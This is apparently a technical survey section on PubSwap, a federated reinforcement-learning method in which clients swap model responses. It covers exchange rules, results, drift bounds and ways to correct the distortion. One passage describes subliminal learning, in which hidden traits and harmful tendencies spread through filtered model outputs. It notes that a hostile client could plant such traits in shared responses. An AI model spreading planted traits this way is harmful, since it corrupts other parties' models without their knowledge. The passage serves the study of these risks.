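| Best suited to | Different architectures with one tokenizer, and tasks with short answers | Different models or tokenizers, and open-ended tasks | Improving one model on the server with the clients' expertise |

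## Mixing other clients' responses into a reinforcement learning step

If all eight responses in a client's group for a question are wrong, the client's model learns nothing from that question under GRPO, even when another client's model answers it easily. PubSwap lets clients exchange complete responses to public questions during training, so that a correct response from one client can replace a wrong one in another client's group.

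### One round of PubSwap

The method of Nayak and colleagues needs public questions with known answers. It has two main settings: the number of local steps per round, τ, and the swap period, which is the number of local steps in each cycle that ends with one public step. A round runs as follows:

1. The server sends every client the current shared adapter.
2. Each client takes GRPO steps on its private questions, one fewer than the swap period, with K responses per question.
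3. The server draws a batch of public questions and sends the same batch to all clients. Each client samples K responses to each question and uploads the texts.
4. The server uses an exchange rule to put together a group of K responses per question for each client. Each client takes one GRPO step on its groups. This is the public step.
5. The clients repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have taken τ local steps.
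6. Each client uploads its adapter. The server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, with equal weight for every client, and the next round begins.

The main experiments used eight responses per question and a swap period of 2, so every second step was public. At τ = 120, a round had 60 private and 60 public steps, and a run of 360 steps had three rounds.

Nayak and colleagues call the extra communication negligible, and a rough calculation supports this for the amount of data. Their four-billion-parameter model trained on four questions per step and wrote at most 2,048 tokens per response. At four bytes per token, a client uploads at most 0.26 MB per public step, or 47 MB over 180 public steps. Chen and colleagues report 252 MB for one upload of a rank-32 adapter for a model of this size, or 756 MB over three rounds. However, the clients also have to wait for the slowest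 one each time they communicate, which in this example is 3 times to average adapters and 180 times to exchange responses. This waiting could matter more than the amount of data for hospitals with unequal hardware.

### The two exchange rules

Nayak and colleagues tested two rules for step 4. Under the Random rule, the server pools all clients' responses to a question, draws K at random, and sends the same K to every client. With four clients and K = 8, the pool has 32 responses, and on average two of the eight that a client trains on are its own.

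The Balanced rule starts from the client's own responses. Let c be the number that are correct.

- If c is at least K/2, the client trains on its own responses only.
- If c is below K/2, correct responses from other clients replace K/2 − c of the client's wrong ones. If the other clients have fewer correct responses than that, all of them go in.

These borrowed texts are called donor responses. The rule does not specify which of the wrong responses to drop; the simplest option is to choose at random. Under both rules, the client computes the advantages from the rewards in the new group, not the original one. In their analysis, Nayak and colleagues take the old token probabilities in GRPO's ratio from the receiving client's model, as if that model had written the donor response.

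Suppose four hospitals' models each generate eight responses to a public question about a disease that only the first hospital has treated, and they get 6, 1, 0 and 0 right. Under Balanced, the first hospital keeps its own group, the second borrows three correct responses, and the other two borrow four each. Under Random, all four hospitals train on the same eight responses, drawn from a pool in which only 7 of 32 are correct. Such a group has 1.75 correct responses on average. About one time in ten it has none, and the first hospital has then replaced a useful group with one its model can't learn from.

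### Balanced with eight responses

The second hospital has one correct response and seven wrong ones. Without an exchange, the correct response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Balanced replaces 4 − 1 = 3 wrong responses, which leaves four correct and four wrong. The mean reward is now 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are

(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

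The hospital's model would have learned from its one success even without the exchange. After the exchange, that success carries less than half its former weight, and texts from other models carry three quarters of the positive weight. The step therefore teaches the model several ways of reaching the answer instead of strongly reinforcing the one it found. It also penalises each of the four remaining mistakes more heavily.

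The third hospital has no correct response, so the reward gives no gradient for this question. Once four donor responses replace four of its wrong ones, the donor responses get an advantage of +1 and the four remaining wrong responses get −1. The model then learns to give more probability to solutions it did not find in eight attempts. Nayak and colleagues compare this to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from texts that others have written, but an ordinary supervised step would not also make the model's own mistakes less probable.

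The table gives the advantages for other cases, assuming that the other clients supply enough correct responses.

| Own correct responses | Replaced | Advantages before (correct / wrong) | Advantages after (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 for all | +1 / −1 |
| 1 | 3 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1 / −1 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1 / −1 |
| 3 | 1 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +1 / −1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 / −1 | unchanged |
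| 6 | 0 | +0.58 / −1.73 | unchanged |
| 8 | 0 | 0 for all | unchanged |

If the other clients have only one correct response between them, the third hospital gets a group with one correct response and seven wrong ones, and the donor response has an advantage of 2.65. If no client has solved the question, the exchange changes nothing. It also doesn't help a client that gets all eight right, because Balanced never adds wrong responses.

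An equal split makes the rewards vary as much as possible, which Nayak and colleagues cite as a reason for stopping at K/2. They note that the earlier evidence for this benefit comes from groups in which the model wrote every response itself, so the benefit may be weaker here.

A client could also get a mixed group by sampling more responses of its own. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G responses has identical rewards as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate. The paper trained a language model agent and gave tasks that had failed every recent trial 16 attempts instead of 8. Of 112 tasks that had failed all four initial trials, 70 then produced a mixed group. At a success rate of 10%, going from 8 attempts to 16 cuts the chance that all attempts fail from 43% to 19%. At 2%, the chance only falls from 85% to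 72%, so a donor with a much higher success rate is most useful for tasks like these.

Part of the benefit of exchanging responses comes from the larger pool. If four clients each answer correctly 10% of the time, the chance that all 32 responses are wrong is only 3.4%, even if the clients have all learned the same things.

Checking the final answer is a weak test for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If all four hospitals guess, each can expect about six of the 24 donor responses from the others to be correct, and the reasoning in those six may be worthless. Ordinary GRPO also rewards lucky guesses, but Balanced brings in more of them.

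### Models, data and training

Nayak and colleagues simulated four clients in every experiment. Two of the three question sets were mathematical. MATH has 12,500 high-school competition problems, and DeepMath has about 103,000 mostly harder ones, of which they used 20,000. The third set contained the medical exam questions described earlier.

| | Private questions per client | Public questions | Test questions |
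|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| DeepMath | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Medical | 3,956 | 1,977 | 1,977 |

The DeepMath public set is three quarters the size of one client's private data and almost a fifth the size of all the clients' private data combined.

The clients' questions differed in topic. For DeepMath, the topic shares came from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions. Its parameter was 0.3 in the main experiments and 0.1 in a more heterogeneous version, because lower values concentrate each client's questions on fewer topics.

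The mathematical experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the medical experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The number before "B" in each name is the parameter count in billions. The mathematical runs lasted 360 steps, and the medical runs lasted 540 steps, or 600 when τ = 120. Each GRPO step included two gradient updates on the same responses.

### Results by number of local steps

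The table shows test accuracy in percent at the end of training. The first figure in each pair is for federated averaging with GRPO, and the second is for PubSwap with the Balanced rule and a swap period of 2.

| Test and model | Untrained | τ = 10 | τ = 40 | τ = 90 | τ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath, Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 48.9 / 51.1 | 52.7 / 53.0 | 50.4 / 53.3 | 50.7 / 55.8 |
| The same, more heterogeneous | 14.9 | not reported | 52.0 / 53.0 | 51.6 / 56.7 | 51.3 / 54.9 |
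| DeepMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.9 | 51.0 / 52.4 | 52.3 / 53.1 | 50.5 / 50.8 | 49.3 / 53.1 |
| DeepMath, Qwen3-4B | 51.1 | 66.9 / 70.0 | 66.5 / 65.4 | 67.0 / 70.2 | 67.4 / 70.5 |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 55.2 | 77.9 / 77.0 | 75.6 / 76.7 | 75.5 / 76.9 | 75.9 / 76.6 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 73.5 / 72.4 | 72.3 / 71.6 | 71.9 / 72.5 | 71.1 / 71.9 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 49.2 | 58.7 / 57.5 | 58.2 / 59.4 | 57.9 / 58.5 | 56.0 / 58.1 |

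PubSwap did better in 22 of the 27 comparisons. The five where it did worse were all at τ = 10 or τ = 40, and included both MATH comparisons at τ = 10. It did better in all 14 comparisons at τ = 90 and τ = 120, with average gains of 2.0 and 2.7 points respectively. This pattern is consistent with PubSwap limiting drift, which should help most when clients train for a long time between averaging steps.

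The individual figures are less certain, because Nayak and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two independent results would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, though probably somewhat less here because both methods were tested on the same questions. Training adds more variation. In their own federated GRPO experiments, Chen and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.9 points for plain averaging. The gain of 5.1 points on DeepMath at τ = 120 is therefore probably real, while most differences of about one point could be chance. The 14 wins together are better evidence than any one of them, but they are not all independent, because several share a model, a dataset or test questions.

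The size of PubSwap's lead can also depend on which checkpoints are compared. On the medical questions at τ = 120, it leads the baseline by 2.1 points at the end of training but by only 0.4 when each method's best checkpoint is used (58.1 against 57.7), because the baseline got worse late in the run. On DeepMath with Qwen3-1.7B at τ = 120, the lead is 5.1 points either way.

For a federation that can average frequently, the relevant comparison is between methods at their own best τ. On that basis, PubSwap leads by 3.1 points on DeepMath with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. It leads by 0.7 points on the medical questions but trails by about one point on MATH with both models. Much of its value therefore lies in making long rounds less harmful. One reason may be that half of its steps are public, so a client takes only 60 private steps in a round of 120.

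The results on the more heterogeneous split support the drift explanation less strongly. If heterogeneity held back plain averaging, a more uneven split should have lowered its accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points at τ = 40 but rose by 1.2 at τ = 90 and by 0.6 at τ = 120. PubSwap beat plain averaging in all three comparisons on this split, but its lead grew at τ = 90 and shrank at τ = 120, so the results don't show that its advantage grows with heterogeneity.

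These results also depend on whether PubSwap uses Random or Balanced, and on its swap period. Nayak and colleagues found that Random can beat Balanced at τ = 10 or 40 but can become unstable in longer rounds, and that a swap period of 2 is not always best.

### The FedProx baseline

The experiments with the two smaller Qwen models included a second baseline, FedProx, which is a standard remedy for drift in supervised federated training. It adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) gives the objective for hospital k as

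Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − wₜ‖²

where Fₖ is the hospital's ordinary loss, wₜ are the shared parameters at the start of the round, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The further a client moves from wₜ, the harder the penalty pulls it back.

The earlier example with two clients and one parameter shows why this can work. The best shared value was 9, but plain averaging approached 5 as rounds grew longer. With the penalty, very long rounds give 6.4 for μ = 1 and 8.4 for μ = 10. A larger μ slows training, though. At μ = 10, each round covers only about 28% of the remaining distance to 8.4.

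Nayak and colleagues tried FedProx with μ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for each model and reported the best result. FedProx still did worse than plain averaging in 11 of 16 settings. On DeepMath with Qwen3-1.7B at τ = 120, it reached 47.7%, compared with 50.7% for plain averaging and 55.8% for PubSwap.

Their possible explanation is that limiting changes in the parameters does not necessarily limit changes in what the model writes. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token affects all later ones, so small differences in probability compound. If an update makes every token of a 1,000-token response 1% less probable, the whole response becomes about 23,000 times less probable. Two models with very similar parameters could therefore write quite different solutions.

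This is plausible, but Nayak and colleagues did not test it, and FedProx does sometimes help with GRPO. Chen and colleagues compared FedProx with plain averaging for four models that process images and text. It raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model from 35.6% to 39.3% on geometry questions, but lowered it from 38.6% to 36.1% on a broader set of reasoning problems. FedProx did better in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset and worse in three, often by very little. The PubSwap experiments may have had a more specific problem. For example, the penalty applied to the two adapter matrices separately, although the change to the model depends on their product.

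### What the baselines did not use

PubSwap's clients trained on the public questions, whereas Nayak and colleagues describe the baselines as sampling only from each client's private data.

The public set changed which questions PubSwap's clients saw but not how much they trained, because all methods took the same number of steps. At eight questions per step, a run of 360 steps covers 2,880 questions, so the 4,000 private questions that each DeepMath client held were enough for a full run. The public set, like the test set, is meant to represent the topics of all clients. A client with mostly algebra problems would therefore practise other topics in half of its steps, even if the clients exchanged no responses.

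The results can show that a federation with such a public set does better to use it this way than to ignore it, at least when rounds are long, but not how much exchanging responses contributes. The image experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Achanta and Reed suggest that the shared questions matter a lot.

As with FedCoFiT, a run in which each client trained on its own responses to the public questions would show how much exchanging responses helps. Another useful baseline would be a single model trained only on the public questions. If that model did as well as PubSwap, the private data would have added nothing, and the hospitals would not need a federation.

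### Evidence on the exchange itself

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison outside federated learning in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, using no private data and never averaging the models' parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base side by side on the same MATH questions, with and without an exchange, so any gain had to come from the exchanged information and not from extra questions.

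One of their rules resembles Balanced when a client has no correct response. If all of a model's responses to a question are wrong and the other model has solved it, the learner receives one correct response y* and adds the term

−λ · log π(y* | x)

to its loss. Here π(y* | x) is the probability that the learner gives to this response for question x, and λ sets the weight of the term. This is ordinary imitation, and GRPO on the model's own responses continues unchanged. With this rule, both models stayed level with or ahead of models trained alone at nearly every checkpoint, and they reached the final accuracy of those models earlier. Putting all responses from both models into one group, which is closer to Random, lowered average accuracy. So an exchange can help without any additional questions, but it can also do harm. Each result comes from a single training run.

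Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *Sharing is Caring*. They trained eight models, each with half a billion parameters, on automatically generated puzzles. In every round, each model learned from eight questions, each with eight responses. They varied how many of these questions, together with their responses, came from other models.

| Own questions / others' questions | Total reward during training |
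|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 562 |
| 6 / 2 | 854 |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 / 6 | 946 |

An equal mix of a model's own questions and others' nearly doubled the total reward compared with training alone. When six of the eight questions came from others, rewards rose and fell sharply. The comparison is biased towards the exchange because models that took part discarded shared groups in which all advantages were zero, while models that trained alone had no larger pool to choose from and kept all their groups, including those that gave no training signal. Some of the gain may therefore come from this filtering.

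Amico and colleagues also dropped a reward for correct formatting, because the right format spread among the models almost immediately without it. Exchanged responses can evidently pass on simple habits as well as subject knowledge. This may matter for PubSwap too. Qwen3-1.7B started at 14.9% on DeepMath, well below the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. If many of its early answers hit that limit, it would have learned from correct donor responses to finish within it, and a client would not need special private data to supply such responses.

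Nayak and colleagues also report no results for clients that train alone on their private data. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) included this baseline in *Fed-GRPO*. (Their method is separate from Zhu and colleagues' FedGRPO.) They divided MATH among five clients by difficulty and tested on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
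|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Each client alone | 37.5 | 64.4 |
| Federated averaging, weighted by amount of data | 37.1 | 65.7 |
| Federated averaging, equal weights | 36.4 | 65.4 |
| Pooled data | 40.2 | 66.4 |

Clients training alone achieved 79% of the improvement from pooled data with the smaller model and 67% with the larger one. With the smaller model, federated averaging did slightly worse than training alone. These clients trained all parameters and averaged after every five steps, so the figures may not apply to adapters and long rounds. Still, they show that a method can beat federated averaging and leave a hospital no better off than training alone.

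## How exchanged responses distort training and how to limit it

Replacing a client's wrong answers with correct ones from other clients changes the gradient the client follows. Nayak and colleagues call this change distortion, defined as the expected gradient with exchanged responses minus the expected gradient from the client's own responses to the same prompts. Some distortion is intended, because a client that gets every answer wrong would otherwise learn nothing from the question. Too much can make training unstable or undo what the model has already learned.

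### Where the distortion comes from

GRPO's gradient is correct only for responses the model sampled itself. Donor responses are off-policy because another model sampled them. If the third hospital's model would write a certain solution once in a million attempts, its own groups would almost never contain it, but a donor can put it into the group at any public step, with a full advantage of +1.

Balanced also selects donor responses for being correct, which distorts training even if the clients' models are identical. Suppose four copies of a model each answer a question correctly 10% of the time. An ordinary group of eight responses contains 0.8 correct ones on average, but a Balanced group contains about 2.8. Comparing the models' probabilities would not reveal this distortion, because the models don't differ.

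Donor responses also raise the group's average reward, which changes the advantages of the client's own responses. For example, when four donor responses enter a group with no correct response, the advantage of the client's remaining incorrect responses falls from 0 to −1. This would happen even if the client used the donor rewards only to compute the average and never trained on the donor responses.

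A shifted average is sometimes harmless. For any model π,

Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

so subtracting the same constant from every reward for a prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Under Balanced, however, the number of donor responses depends on how many of the client's own were correct. The shift is therefore not a constant, and the argument does not apply.

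Finally, the exchange adds sampling noise. Unlike the other effects, this noise averages out over many steps. Normally four clients write 32 different responses to a question, and averaging their adapters cancels part of the randomness. Under Random, all four train on the same eight responses, so averaging cancels much less. The penalties on a client's own mistakes can also be mostly noise. By the equation above, ∇log π averages to zero over all of a model's responses, so if nearly all of them are wrong, its average over the wrong ones is also close to zero. Penalising four wrong responses then has little systematic effect but still moves the parameters.

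### Why clipping can miss the mismatch

GRPO's clipping limits the influence of tokens whose probability ratio leaves a band around 1. Whether this protects against unsuitable donor responses depends on the ratio's denominator. Suppose the donor's model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the receiving client's model gives it 0.01. If the denominator is the donor's probability, the ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which reflects the mismatch. If the denominator is the probability from the client's own model just before the step, the ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1. Every token in a donor response then starts at a ratio of 1, however unlikely it is under the client's model, and clipping only limits how far that model moves during the step.

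PubSwap's analysis uses the client's own model in the denominator. SAPO, a method that Amico and colleagues tested on puzzles, does the same. Each model in SAPO treats shared responses as if it had written them, "regardless of how unlikely".

Liu and colleagues measured this effect by pooling the responses of their two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math ended at 69% accuracy when the ratio used the writing model's probabilities and at 58% when it used the learner's own. Without the correction, Qwen3 peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%. These are single runs, but the differences are large. Pooling brings in wrong responses as well as correct ones, so the same omission may harm Balanced less.

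In the same work, about 20% of token ratios fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 for responses passed from Qwen3 to Qwen2.5-Math, and 10% of responses contained at least one ratio above 10. PubSwap's clients all start from the same model, so the mismatch between them should be smaller, with ratios closer to 1, at least early in a round.

### Why exact reweighting fails on long texts

The textbook correction multiplies the gradient of a whole response by π(y | x)/μ(y | x), where π is the receiving model and μ is the donor. This removes the mismatch on average, provided that the donor can produce every response the receiving model can. But the ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 0.98, the product is about 0.00004, and the response has almost no effect on the update. If each has a ratio of 1.02, the product is about 20,000, and that single response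 outweighs the rest of the batch.

Liu and colleagues express the problem as a bound on the variance of the corrected gradient:

variance ≤ A²G²(1 + χ²)

Here A bounds the size of the advantages, G bounds the gradient of a response's log-probability, and 1 + χ² is the average squared ratio over the donor's responses. If tokens were independent and each had an average squared ratio of 1.02, the average for a 500-token response would again be about 20,000. Clipping the ratio caps the variance but reintroduces bias.

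Per-token ratios avoid the long product and are the usual compromise. They correct only part of the mismatch, because they leave out how unlikely the receiving model was to write the text before each token. Neither kind of ratio corrects for the selection of correct responses. Both also give very little weight to solutions that the receiving model is unlikely to write, although supplying such solutions is a main reason for the exchange.

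If the mismatch is left uncorrected, pooling can move training in the wrong direction as well as make it inefficient. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which a question has one right answer and two wrong ones, and the learner trains on the other model's answers as if they were its own. The last column shows how the learner's probabilities initially change per unit of step size.

| Answer | Learner | Other model | Change in learner |
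|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.333 | 0.04 | −0.004 |
| Learner's usual mistake | 0.627 | 0.04 | +0.021 |
| Other model's usual mistake | 0.040 | 0.92 | −0.017 |

Most of the pooled answers contain a mistake that the learner rarely makes. Penalising that mistake shifts probability to the learner's own usual mistake and makes the right answer slightly less likely. Random could fail in this way, but not Balanced, because it never brings in wrong responses.

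### PubSwap's drift bounds

Nayak and colleagues derive one bound on drift for private steps and another for public steps. They assume plain gradient steps with one update per batch, whereas their experiments used the AdamW optimiser and two updates. Take two clients, n and m, whose parameters are a distance Δₜ apart. After a step of size η with gradients gₙ and gₘ,

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + η · ‖gₙ − gₘ‖

On a private step, part of the difference between the gradients comes from the clients' different parameters. This part is at most LΔₜ, where L limits how fast gradients change with the parameters. The difference between their data adds up to ζ, and the random choice of prompts and responses adds noise. The result is the bound given at the start for private training:

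Private step: Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL) · Δₜ + ηζ + noise

On a public step, both clients use the same prompts. This removes ζ, along with the noise from drawing different prompts, but it brings in the distortion. If ωₙ and ωₘ are the sizes of the two clients' distortions, then

Public step: Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL_pub) · Δₜ + η(ωₙ + ωₘ) + noise

L_pub is the counterpart of L for public prompts. Nayak and colleagues expect it to be smaller, because L has to cover every batch that any client might draw, but the analysis does not guarantee this. If L_pub equals L and the noise levels are equal, the public bound is lower whenever ωₙ + ωₘ is less than ζ. A public step should therefore help most when the clients' private data differ greatly and exchanging responses causes little distortion.

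To limit the distortion itself, Nayak and colleagues make the replacements one at a time. Let M be the number of replaced responses for a prompt, and β the largest change in the expected gradient that a single replacement can cause. M replacements can then change it by at most M times β, so

ω ≤ the average over the batch of E[M] · β

Under Balanced, M is at most K/2 minus the number of the client's own correct responses. M should therefore fall as the client gets better at the public prompts. β should be small when donor responses resemble what the client's model would write, so it may rise during a long round as the models drift apart.

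This bound can be well above the actual distortion. For a client with no correct response, the first donor response gives a full-sized gradient to a group that had none, and the next three mainly redistribute the weight. If the individual responses' gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, all four replacements together change the total only as much as the first does alone, but the bound counts that change four times.

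### An example with alternating steps

The table shows the bound on the distance between two clients' parameters in an example that ignores noise and starts both clients from the same parameters. ηL and ηL_pub are both 0.05. The difference in private data adds 0.10 to the bound at each private step, and the two distortions together add 0.04 at each public step.

| After step | Only private steps | Private and public steps in turn |
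|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.305 |
| 10 | 1.258 | 0.890 |
| 120 | 696 | 492 |

Alternating lowers the bound by 29% at every even step. If the distortions added 0.16 instead of 0.04, alternating would raise the bound to 1.63 after ten steps. The values at step 120 are far too large to predict anything about a real run.

The values in both columns keep growing. Even with no distortion, a public step multiplies the bound by 1.05, so the analysis doesn't prove that public steps bring clients closer together, though they may in practice. If two clients each take a step of size 0.1, the gap between them shrinks by 10% on the loss (x − 9)²/2 and grows by 10% on the loss −(x − 9)²/2, which curves the other way. L is 1 for both losses, so a bound that depends only on L has to allow for growth.

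The bound also adds the two distortions when they push both clients in the same direction, which would not separate them. Clients that stay close together may still be learning the wrong thing. Random gives every client the same group, which could keep the clients together while moving them all in a poor direction. Nayak and colleagues offer the analysis mainly as intuition. They report accuracy in their experiments but not the distance between clients, so the results do not settle whether public steps reduce drift.

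### FedCoFiT's three error terms

Abourayya and colleagues analyse FedCoFiT, in which all clients train on the same pseudo-label for each public prompt. The analysis compares the gradient from B pseudo-labelled examples with an ideal gradient, from prompts and answers that represent all clients. If no single example has a gradient longer than G, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the gap stays below the following limit throughout T training steps:

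G√(2D) + 2Gu + 4G√((2/B)(d ln 5 + ln(2T/ρ)))

The part with D covers prompt mismatch, where D is the KL divergence between the clients' prompts and the public ones. The part with u covers wrong pseudo-labels. It uses the total variation distance between the ideal answers and the pseudo-labels, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of texts. The remaining part is the error from using a finite sample to train d parameters.

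The finite-sample part is too loose to predict anything. With a million trainable parameters and 500 examples, it is

4G√(0.004 × 1,609,438) ≈ 321G

Both gradients are averages of vectors no longer than G, so the gap between them cannot exceed 2G. The formula's bound falls below 2G only with about 12.9 million examples. The bound is so large because the proof limits the error in up to 5ᵈ directions at once. For independent examples, a standard calculation limits the root-mean-square error to G/√B, or about 0.045G here, so sampling error is probably a much smaller problem than the formula implies.

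The other two parts are also hard to use. D is infinite if the public set lacks some kind of prompt that the clients have. And u is close to 1 for almost any long text, because if the server always sends the same pseudo-label for a prompt, the distance is 1 minus the ideal probability of that exact wording. A perfect answer would therefore look almost as bad as a wrong one.

The analysis then uses the gap to bound the average squared gradient over the run, which should be small when training has nearly settled. The gap adds three quarters of its square to the bound, and more training does not reduce this term. Even if the gap is capped at 2G, the term can reach 3G², while the squared gradient can never exceed G², so the guarantee would hold for a model that had learned nothing. The bound also leaves out the effect of taking several local steps between rounds, so it does not address drift.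 The formula is more useful as a checklist of what can go wrong with a public set than as a forecast.

### Random and Balanced as rounds get longer

Random can beat Balanced when clients take 10 or 40 local steps per round, but it loses this advantage at 90 or 120 steps, where training can become unstable, especially for Qwen3-1.7B. Nayak and colleagues give no figures for this comparison. They suggest that donor responses become more off-policy as the clients drift apart, and that Balanced limits this problem by keeping more of each client's own responses.

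The selection for correctness may explain why Random can perform better in short rounds. Just after a synchronisation, all clients have the same model, so eight responses drawn at random from their pool are equivalent to eight of the client's own. Random therefore causes no distortion at that point, while Balanced still does. Later in a long round, on average, six of the eight responses in a Random group come from models that have diverged from the client's, and they include those models' mistakes. This explanation fits the reported pattern, but Nayak and colleagues did not test it.

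### Experiments that isolate parts of the exchange

SAPO helps to separate these effects because a model receives another model's question with all eight of that model's responses, and compares those responses only with one another. The exchange is off-policy, but it does not change the advantages of the model's own responses.

In Amico and colleagues' experiment, total reward fell from 1,093 when four of the eight groups were external to 946 when six were, and rewards oscillated strongly. Filtering the shared groups may have inflated the gains from sharing, but it is unlikely to explain this fall, because the setting with six external groups had the most filtered data.

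Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse ones, and that the shared pool deteriorated because each model contributed too little. The pool was smaller because each of the eight models had only two questions of its own per round. Together they wrote 128 responses in total, compared with 512 when they did not share. The fall in performance is therefore good evidence that heavy exchange can do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from mismatch.

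A larger test ran on thousands of volunteers' machines and sampled shared responses without filtering them. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did better when they exchanged responses than when they trained alone, so the benefit doesn't come only from filtering. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way. This comparison is less controlled than the first because the volunteers' hardware and participation varied.

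Liu and colleagues use "rollout sharing" to mean pooling responses, and "success sharing" to mean that a learner with no correct response imitates one correct text. They also tested "advantage sharing", which passes on only the rewards. These rewards change the average that the learner compares its own responses with. The table compares all three with the other exchanges.

| Exchange | Trains on other models' texts | Selects correct texts | Changes advantages of own responses |
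|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | No | Yes |
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | Yes, when donor responses come in |
| SAPO | Yes | No, but drops groups without a gradient | No |
| Rollout sharing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage sharing | No | No | Yes |
| Success sharing | Yes, one per failed question | Yes | No |

Success sharing gave the best average accuracy and rollout sharing the worst, even with the corrected ratio. Advantage sharing matched or beat training alone for most of the run, so changing the average reward can be harmless or even useful. In a separate measurement, though, the pooled average reversed the sign of the learner's advantage on 8% to 10% of prompts. Random changes to the average lowered accuracy, so the other model's rewards evidently carried useful information.

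This comparison did not include Balanced, which intervenes much more strongly than success sharing. Balanced can insert four texts at full weight, while success sharing inserts one at a weight of 0.1. In a sample of 256 questions, success sharing applied to only nine for one model and seven for the other.

Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning each model on the other's correct responses after reinforcement learning had finished. This left the models 8.1 and 6.9 points below reinforcement learning alone, whereas success sharing during training left them about 1 and 4 points above it. The later fine-tuning also used a higher learning rate and included questions that the learner could already solve, so timing is not the only difference. Still, the result shows that correct text from another model can undo part of what a model has learned.

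### What else exchanged text can carry

Checking the final answer in a donor response does little to verify the rest of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything with a visible link to the trait, then trained a second model on what remained. That model named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

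Clients in a federation usually share a base model and return to common parameters after every round, so they meet the condition for this effect. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a teacher and a student start from the same parameters, one small step of imitating the teacher's outputs does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This gives some reason to expect that exchanging text brings clients' models closer together, which PubSwap's bounds do not show. It also suggests that a donor's unrelated traits can pass to other clients along with its correct answers, whether those traits arose by accident or a hostile client planted them.

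The risk in an actual exchange is uncertain. Cloud and colleagues trained on thousands of texts from one teacher, while a PubSwap client mixes a few responses from several donors with its own. PubSwap also averages adapters, which can spread traits even when clients exchange no text. The finding matters more for FedCoFiT, whose clients share only text. Giving those clients different base models would probably reduce the effect.

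Exchanging responses may also make the models' writing less varied. In the earlier example, four hospitals get 6, 1, 0 and 0 responses right. Balanced then fills 11 places with donor responses, using only seven different texts, and about ten of the 11 come from the first hospital's model. FedCoFiT's training texts vary even less, since all its clients train on a single text per public prompt.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme form of this loss in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. When they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, rare content disappeared first. Federated clients also train on private data, which should slow the loss. But in GRPO, private data supply only the questions and answers, and the models still generate the texts they train on.

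Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is avoidable. Rollout sharing lowered the stronger model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. Success sharing kept entropy at or slightly above its level in training alone. Variety also matters for the exchange itself, because as models become more alike, donors' responses add less beyond extra attempts. On 500 MATH questions, the second model in each pair solved between 21% and 26% of those that the first had failed.

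### Limiting the distortion

The most direct remedy is to exchange less. A client can accept donor responses only when it has no correct response of its own, accept only one or two, or give them a smaller weight. It can also put them in a separate imitation term, as success sharing does, so that they don't change the advantages of its own responses. Liu and colleagues' results favour this approach, though they come from two models whose parameters were never averaged. A federation with very hard public questions might need more donor responses than this allows.

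If clients mix donor responses into GRPO groups, the donor can send each token's probability along with the text, and the recipient can use it as the denominator of the importance ratio. Clipping is then based on the actual mismatch between the two models. At two bytes per probability and four per token, sending the probabilities increases the upload by half, but it is still small compared with an adapter.

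Another option is to choose among correct donor responses. The receiving client can score the candidates with its own model and prefer those with higher per-token likelihood. This should lower β, the sensitivity to a single replacement. It would also favour solutions similar to those the client's model already produces, so always taking the most likely candidate could defeat the purpose of the exchange. Drawing at random from the more likely half would be a reasonable compromise to test.

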